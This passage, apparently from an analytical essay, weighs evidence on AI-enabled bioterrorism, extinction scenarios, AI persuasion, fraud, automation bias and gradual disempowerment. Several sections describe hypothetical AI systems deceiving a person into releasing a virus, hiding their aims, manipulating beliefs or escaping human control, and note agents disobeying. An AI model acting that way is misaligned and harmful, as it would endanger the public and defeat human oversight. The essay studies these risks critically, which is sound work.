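The desire to commit mass murder and the skill to do it may well be related. Acquiring advanced scientific skills takes years of patient work alongside teachers and colleagues, and someone consumed by hatred or delusion may never complete it. If would-be mass killers are ten times less likely than other people to acquire the skills, the expected number of people with both drops from eight to 0.8. Aum's earthquake device also suggests that beliefs strange enough to justify ending the world can spoil a group's judgement about how to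 do it.

AI could remove part of this filter by giving expert help to people who would never have finished the training. That is the best reason not to assume that attacks will remain as rare as they have been. But someone too disorganised to complete a degree may also be unable to carry out a long project, even with an AI system's help.

### Which links in Pinker's chain could AI weaken?

Pinker accepts that a malevolent person could in theory unleash mass destruction, but argues that many things would have to go right. The evildoer would have to combine a "thirst for pointless mass murder" with technological brilliance. He would have to recruit and manage accomplices who were perfectly secretive, loyal and competent. The operation would have to survive detection, betrayal, police stings, blunders and bad luck. Each requirement lowers the chance of success. If four of them each had an independent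 one-in-ten chance of being met, all four would be met only once in 10,000 cases.

AI most directly reduces the need for brilliance, because expert advice on demand can supply some of what the plotter doesn't know. It could also reduce the need for accomplices. If AI agents take over the planning and research, fewer people have to keep the secret or share an ideology that almost nobody holds. This would weaken the obstacle that reassures Kallenborn and Ackerman. But AI agents are an imperfect replacement for accomplices because they may disobey, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

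The physical work is a tougher obstacle. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a dangerous virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model. If it were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too. Plotters also still risk detection. An AI company that monitors how people use its models may notice a plot that the police would miss, though it can't monitor someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer.

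### How attempts add up

Pinker's chain describes a single plot. When there are many plotters, the relevant probability is that at least one of them succeeds. If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives results for some illustrative values.

| Number of attempts | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each | 10% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
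| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

With a 1% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 63%. The technology is the same in both cases, and only the number of attempts differs. While the chances are small, multiplying the attempts by ten raises the risk about as much as making each attempt ten times as likely to succeed. Tests of AI models can help estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed, but they provide almost no information about how many people will try, so risk models have to treat the number of attackers as a separate input.

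The formula can mislead when the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 1% is the chance that a method works at all. If it doesn't work, every attempt fails, so the chance of at least one success stays at 1% however many people try. Attempts can also affect one another. A first attack would bring tighter security, but it would also show others that such an attack is possible, which Bostrom thinks would make imitation more likely.

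### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much AI raises an unskilled person's chance of success. The best public evidence on uplift in practical laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

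The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Experts and superforecasters (generalists with proven forecasting records) had expected 27% and 12%.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore modestly reduce the chance of success or substantially increase it. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

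Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a novice would struggle to spot. AI helped novices far more with computer-based biology tasks than with hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that it raised their accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

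If we multiply each attempt's 1% chance of success by the 1.4, purely as an illustration, it rises to 1.4%, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds rises from 9.6% to 13%. If 90 more people each made an attempt, with the chance per attempt still at 1%, the chance of at least one success would rise to 63%. The trial could not measure whether AI leads more people to make an attempt, because it paid participants to attend and told them what to achieve. However, the group with AI started tasks more often, which hints at such an effect. If AI also makes a daunting project look manageable to someone who wants to commit murder, it could increase the number of attempts.

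The trial dates from mid-2025, and its participants worked mainly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. All of these models now have successors, and Hong and colleagues point to newer specialised systems that make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the weaknesses that held their participants back. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, the result may overstate the danger in one respect, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, which a real plotter would have to obtain without attracting attention.

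Public statements about later models are harder to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its AI for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times. In one case, someone asked Claude to help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines. A refused request therefore doesn't show that the person wanted to kill anyone, and refusals can't be used to count attempts to cause harm. They also don't show how much the model would have helped.

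### Could an attack kill everyone?

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and the team then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

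The team thought nuclear weapons could not make humanity extinct. Even if all the world's more than 12,000 warheads exploded, people are so numerous and dispersed that some would probably survive. Pathogens were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but a secret industrial effort to release far more potent greenhouse gases could.

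The team concluded that none of this could happen by accident and that an AI system would need four things to bring it about: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running once no people were left to maintain it. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but he opposes halting AI development because he thinks its benefits are too valuable to give up for such an uncertain danger.

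By 2026 he was stating the sceptical case more sharply. In remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he said forecasts of AI-driven extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because each depends on critical, untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. This is a fair objection to a precise percentage, but it isn't evidence that the true risk is low, and his own team could not rule extinction out.

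RAND's standard, extinction, is also much stricter than Bostrom's. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not meet it, but would kill more than three times as many people as Bostrom's threshold for devastation requires. Someone could therefore accept all of RAND's findings and still worry about mass death.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study leaves out much of the case for a loss of control. An AI system might manipulate people's beliefs so well that they did not resist, or steal money and hire people to do the work. The post concedes that calculation could do little to prove or disprove such a scenario. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project gave Scripps News a similar example of a much smarter system tricking a person into making and releasing a virus. In these scenarios, the number of people who want to cause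 mass death hardly matters, because the people who help don't know what they are contributing to.

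## How easily can AI mislead and persuade people?

An AI system that tricks someone into releasing a virus has to deceive only that one person. Predictions of mass manipulation instead assume that people in general are gullible enough for whoever controls AI to steer what they believe, how they vote or what they do with their money. This is a claim about a tendency, so assessing it requires knowing how large the effect is, how many people it reaches and how long it lasts.

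### The case against gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier disputes the premise that people are easily misled. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews the experimental evidence and concludes that humans have working mechanisms of "epistemic vigilance". They compare a message with what they already believe, and they trust a source more if it seems competent and well-meaning. These checks can also lead people to reject a true claim because it conflicts with a false belief.

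Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, applied this view to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request. Commentators feared that it would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. The paper argued that demand limits the consumption of misinformation more than supply does. Plenty of misinformation online already went unseen, and a small group of very active users did most of the consuming, so everyone else would rarely see better fakes. Reliable publishers can use AI too, and because people see so much more reliable content, AI would have to boost the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation. Tailoring was limited mainly by the cost of reaching people, which AI did little to lower.

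They relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and acknowledged that the effects might be worse elsewhere. In a footnote, they set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then feed them falsehoods. That was reasonable in 2023, but the most worrying evidence since then comes from conversations with chatbots.

### What happened in the elections

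The 2024 elections were an early test. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received robocalls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reached a similar conclusion and argued that politicians' willingness to lie had mattered much more.

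Spending on AI-generated advertisements in American elections rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in the November 2026 midterms, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon, but both men won. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

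An election result is weak evidence against the gullibility premise. Nobody assigned the advertisements at random, so we don't know how the same candidates would have done without them. An advertisement could have reduced a candidate's vote share by a point and still left him with a landslide win. Many of these advertisements were also too absurd to fool anyone. One showed El-Sayed in ancient Greek dress inside a Trojan horse. The midterms were therefore a better test of ridicule than of convincing forgery.

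Foreign campaigns struggled to find an audience. The analysis firm Graphika reported that three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles. An Iranian operation instead used ChatGPT to invent journalists and write stories good enough for legitimate outlets to publish, according to Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false accusations from a Russia-linked fake video about Talarico.

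These cases show a weakness in the argument from vigilance. Judging a message by its source protects people only if they can see where it came from, and a newspaper or chatbot that passes on a planted story hides the story's origin. In tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, chatbots did consistently push back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, sometimes including images they had generated themselves.

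Manipulation could also do damage without changing any votes. The communication scholar Saifuddin Ahmed told CNA that he worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions, because the existence of convincing fakes lets people dismiss real evidence. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If so, warnings about manipulation can do harm by making people more suspicious of accurate reporting. About 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, far more than the evidence of any effect justifies.

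### Conversations that change minds

The best evidence for the gullibility premise comes from experiments in which people talk to an AI system. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

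The average effect was 9.4 points on an agreement scale, which does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features they tested would achieve 15.9 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

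That study did not show whether a skilled human could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The 56 elite debaters on the human side, including four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

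The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement, compared with a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the different groups of people. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. Their effect then rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

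The last experiment tested whether people would give money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, giving away some of a small bonus is a much easier decision than agreeing to a monthly payment, and the canvassers had to work by text, so participants couldn't see or hear them.

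In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who responded, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave.

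### Why the AI systems were persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, giving the models personal information about each participant added only 0.43 points to their persuasive effect on average. Many people had feared that AI would persuade by exploiting such information, but the result is much as Simon, Altay and Mercier would have expected. Telling the models to present facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Framing the argument around the participant's own moral values was less effective than the simple instruction.

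The 2026 experiments suggest that AI's persuasive advantage depends on its speed and the length of its messages. Elite debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

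Accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. Fact-checking in the 2025 study rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to keep producing supporting claims runs out of accurate ones.

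Participants in the 2026 study rarely noticed inaccurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Simon and Altay had suggested that language models might be more persuasive when the evidence was on their side, though they called this an open question. In the 2026 study, however, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so any advantage from having the evidence seems to be weak protection against being misled.

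In one sense, people persuaded this way aren't gullible, because it is reasonable to move towards the side that offers more evidence. But nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and vigilance is little help against a plausible false claim about something the listener knows nothing about. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, as we'd expect if prior knowledge offers some defence. Mercier's account seems right about how people judge messages but too optimistic about what happens when they can't check them.

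### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Field research on campaigns has found much smaller effects than these experiments. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments that estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. The results differ partly because an advertisement is not a conversation, but also because a laboratory removes conditions present in real campaigns.

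The most important difference between these experiments and everyday life is attention. Participants in the 2026 political experiments spent a median of 14 minutes in a conversation that the researchers paid them to have. The 2025 participants stayed for about seven exchanges when two would have earned their fee, so money was not their only reason to continue, but they had still signed up for a study. Outside a study, people have other things to do. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. They also report that people ask chatbots for political facts much more often than for judgements.

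People also choose their sources, and those who distrust a chatbot can ignore it. In one survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 27% of respondents trusted generative AI for news and political information. Even people who listen to a chatbot will also hear from friends, journalists and the other side's campaign. An experiment that measures opinion at the end of a single conversation leaves out these other influences.

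Repetition might make up for some of this, since people tend to believe claims they have heard before. But repeated exposure to Donald Trump's false statements increased belief in them among Republicans and reduced it among Democrats. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. People may talk to a chatbot every day, but neither result shows what repeated conversations would do. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

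The effect of AI persuasion on overall opinion depends on how many people it reaches. For a rough calculation, suppose that 8% of the electorate each have one conversation like those in the 2026 study, and that the AI argues for the same policy every time. Average agreement across the electorate would rise by 0.08 × 12.9, or about 1 point. Five to ten months later, 0.08 × 1.9, or about 0.15 points, would remain. If the AI argued for the policy in 60% of the conversations and equally well against it in the other 40%, most of the effect would cancel out, leaving a fifth. The table adds a case in which the conversations reach half of the electorate.

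| Share of electorate reached | Conversations arguing for the policy | Immediate change (points) | Change after 5–10 months (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 8% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 100% | 6.5 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.19 |

The 8% is probably too high for a deliberate campaign, because most of those people were looking for information and may never have faced an attempt to persuade them. Agreement also may not lead to votes, since someone can change their mind about a policy and still vote for their usual party. But if a campaign reaches people in the last few days before an election, its effect has little time to fade, and even a small shift can decide a close race.

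The dystopian version of the premise is closest to the third row, where a persuader reaches many people and nobody argues back. Ordinary election campaigns rarely have those conditions, but a company whose assistant most people used might, and so might a government that controlled every assistant in its country. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the people who build these systems could decide which positions the systems argue for. The danger of mass manipulation therefore depends at least as much on who controls the channels as on how persuadable people are.

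### Fraud needs only a few victims

A fraudster can succeed without shifting average opinion. If a message goes to a million people and fools one in 10,000, 100 people lose money, even though almost everyone was as vigilant as Mercier says. AI can help fraudsters by writing the messages, imitating voices and keeping up many conversations at once, which used to require a large staff.

Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The centre's brochure lists $8.6 billion in investment losses and $3 billion from business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. According to CyberScoop, people aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $7.75 billion in 2025, about 37% of the total.

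It is much less clear how much of this AI caused. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. It found 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That is about 4% of all reported losses. Even if AI caused all of these losses, and there were none like them in 2022, they would account for only about 8% of the increase since then.

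SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". This is partly right, because a victim who never realised that a voice was synthetic would not mention AI in a complaint. The FBI's figures also leave out victims who never report the crime, as CyberScoop points out. But some people who did mention AI would have fallen for an ordinary con anyway, so the figure is not strictly a minimum for the losses that AI caused.

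Complaints that mentioned AI involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. AI may make fraud more lucrative, or criminals may use it mostly in investment schemes, where victims tend to lose large sums even without AI. The published totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Tricking someone into making a virus would be more like fraud than like swinging an election, because an AI system might need only one suitable victim. The failure of AI advertisements to swing the midterms is therefore not very reassuring. But a fraudster can try millions of people and take money from whoever responds, whereas the virus scenario requires someone with laboratory skills and access to carry out a long series of tasks without becoming suspicious. We can't estimate how often that would work from the fraud figures or from a 14-minute conversation about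 public policy.

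## Will people hand over their judgement, work and control?

In predictions of dependence on AI, people give up their judgement, work and control willingly rather than through fraud. Writers often treat three such predictions as one: that people will stop checking what machines tell them, that they will lose their sense of purpose once nobody needs their work, and that society will gradually lose control of its economy and governments without any attack. Any of these could come true without the others. For example, people could lose their jobs even if they still checked what machines told them, and a country could still govern itself after those jobs were gone.

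### When people stop checking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. A doctor with this bias may follow wrong advice from a diagnostic program, or miss a tumour because the program did not flag it. Cognitive offloading means deliberately giving a task to a tool, as when someone does a sum on a calculator. It can be sensible, as long as the person still notices when the answer looks wrong.

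Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tried to separate offloading from "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

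In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

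Participants who asked the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many would have chosen the same tempting answer without help. The fall in accuracy, a better measure of the harm, was 14.3 points across the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. Participants opened it on only 52.8% of those puzzles, so if it had no effect on the rest, accuracy fell by about 27 points where they used it (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

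Deferring to such a chatbot could still improve people's accuracy. If it is right a share *a* of the time, and people go on treating it the same way, their average accuracy is 71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*). This exceeds the 45.8% they manage alone when *a* is above about 0.36, so they could gain on average even from a chatbot that was wrong more often than right. The threshold is so low because people do badly on these puzzles alone. Someone who is nearly always right alone could lose far more accuracy by deferring.

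Circumstances also change how much people check. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents per correct answer, with entry in a lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. But they still got only 45.5% right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had to solve a puzzle alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

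### Experts, and the opposite mistake

Much of the evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work.

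Expertise only partly protects people from accepting an AI system's mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Radiologists may be more careful when a real patient is waiting, but the experiment did test them on their own kind of work.

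People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a machine that is right. Shaw and Nave cite 2015 research showing that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make an error, though they also cite 2019 research showing that people often prefer algorithms to human judgement in structured tasks. False alarms are another common reason people ignore a machine, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

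Medical trials suggest that doctors make this mistake too. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Doctors who had always accepted its answers should have done about as well as it did. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

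The claim that people inevitably trust machines too much is therefore too strong, but checking may decline as AI improves. Someone who finds an error in every tenth answer has a reason to keep looking, but few people will read a thousand correct answers to find one mistake. Skills can also fade. Shaw and Nave mention studies of endoscopy in which doctors who had repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. *Trusting the Tool* lists methods that reduce over-reliance, such as asking people for their own decision before they see the machine's. This uses up some of the time the machine was supposed to save.

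### Personal decisions in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people let AI make decisions about their own lives, which experiments with puzzles and X-rays don't show. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper.

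They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars for someone who has GPS, doesn't count by itself.

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", using the levels none, mild, moderate and severe: the AI might distort the user's picture of reality, the user might delegate moral judgements to it, or the user might delegate personal decisions and actions to it. A severe case of the first kind might be a chatbot confirming someone's delusion that the government is plotting against them.

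Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

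A transcript can show the potential for harm, but rarely whether harm occurred, because it rarely reveals what the user values or does next. The models flagged signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to tell the chatbot.

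In the flagged conversations, users typically asked for a verdict or a script themselves, and few pushed back against what they got. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average, although ratings were below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values. Some people seem to like handing over their decisions, at least until they see the result. The flagged share also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or a change in who leaves ratings caused the rise.

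The study can't show whether anyone becomes more dependent over time, because it treats each conversation separately. It doesn't compare Claude's users with people who take the same questions to a friend or an astrologer, so we don't know whether the users would have judged better without Claude. It covers one company's product, and that company's own models did the rating. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, where "moderate" counts as a match for "severe".

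### Work, leisure and a thousand dollars a month

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people might need to work only about fifteen hours a week. He feared that people had struggled to make a living for so long that they would suffer a general "nervous breakdown" once they no longer had to.

Soon afterwards, the social researchers Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the closure of a textile factory had left most families without work. Their 1933 book describes how the villagers did less even though they had more free time. They borrowed fewer library books, and the men walked slowly, often stopped, and struggled to say how they had spent the day. The women kept busier because they still had households to run. This suggests that the men missed having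 a routine as well as a wage.

OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, tested what happens when people gain money without losing work. In the experiment, 1,000 randomly chosen low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. According to the University of Toronto, OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, and Altman was interested because he believed AI may make some form of basic income necessary. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, reports the results.

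Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, according to Workplace Insight's *If you offer people universal basic income, they work less*. They were also slightly less likely to have a job, and their income apart from the payments fell by about $2,000 a year. The reduction in work may have come mainly from the young. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that employment fell by about 4 percentage points among recipients under 30, with no significant effect among those over 30, though it calls this analysis exploratory. Recipients did not find better jobs. They reported higher well-being in the first year, but Vivalt and colleagues found that it then returned to the comparison group's level.

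We can't tell from the trial how many recipients kept working because they valued the work, although it is sometimes cited as proof that people want to work whatever their income. Most Americans can't live on $12,000 a year, and someone who knows that the payments will stop after three years would be rash to give up a career.

Neither study describes a world in which human labour has little value. Marienthal's villagers lost their wages along with their work, and lived in a society that still expected men to have jobs. The American recipients gained income while they and nearly everyone they knew still had jobs to go to. If AI could do almost all work better and more cheaply, most people might be well off but permanently without paid work. There could be much less shame in being out of work if everyone else were too. But people could not fall back on a job if the payments stopped, so they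 would depend on whoever paid them.

### Losing control without an attack

That dependence is central to the argument of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their reasoning, in outline, is:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
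2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. Companies and governments that keep relying on people fall behind those that switch, so most of them switch.
4. The less an institution needs people, the less it loses by ignoring them.
5. Losses in one area weaken people's position in others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and these in turn shape the economy.
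6. People eventually lose the ability to reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

Taxation shows how the fourth step might work. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If its revenue came from a handful of AI companies instead, it would have more reason to please those companies. Citizens could still go on strike, but no work would stop. A ruler with automated police and weapons would also not have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

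One objection is that the first step is too cynical. Wealthy countries support pensioners and severely disabled people, who may contribute little to the economy, because of law, affection and a sense of justice. Kulveit and colleagues need only claim that usefulness is part of the reason institutions serve people, but the larger that part is, the more worried we should be. The existing cases don't settle how large it is, because no society has yet supported a whole population whose work it did not need. Pensioners, for example, vote and have working relatives who also vote and expect to grow old themselves.

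*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, questions whether handing over control would be bad. It points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI system that shared our aims might govern better, so keeping control could be the worse mistake. This is a good reply to anyone who values human control regardless of its results. But an AI system can serve a ministry or a company faithfully without serving the public. It may not serve the people nominally in charge either, just as the king doesn't decide how to spend the money collected by Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs.

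If AI systems did obey the people at the top, however, those people would still be in control. This could be terrible for everyone else, but power would be concentrated in a few human hands rather than lost by humanity, and guarding against that would take different safeguards.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people hardly resist in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. In his reading, all of the many feedback loops they describe make matters worse. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, given how often people have organised to change the course of a technology. Instead, he thinks that conflict over the expected arrival of powerful AI could itself cause the most serious disruption.

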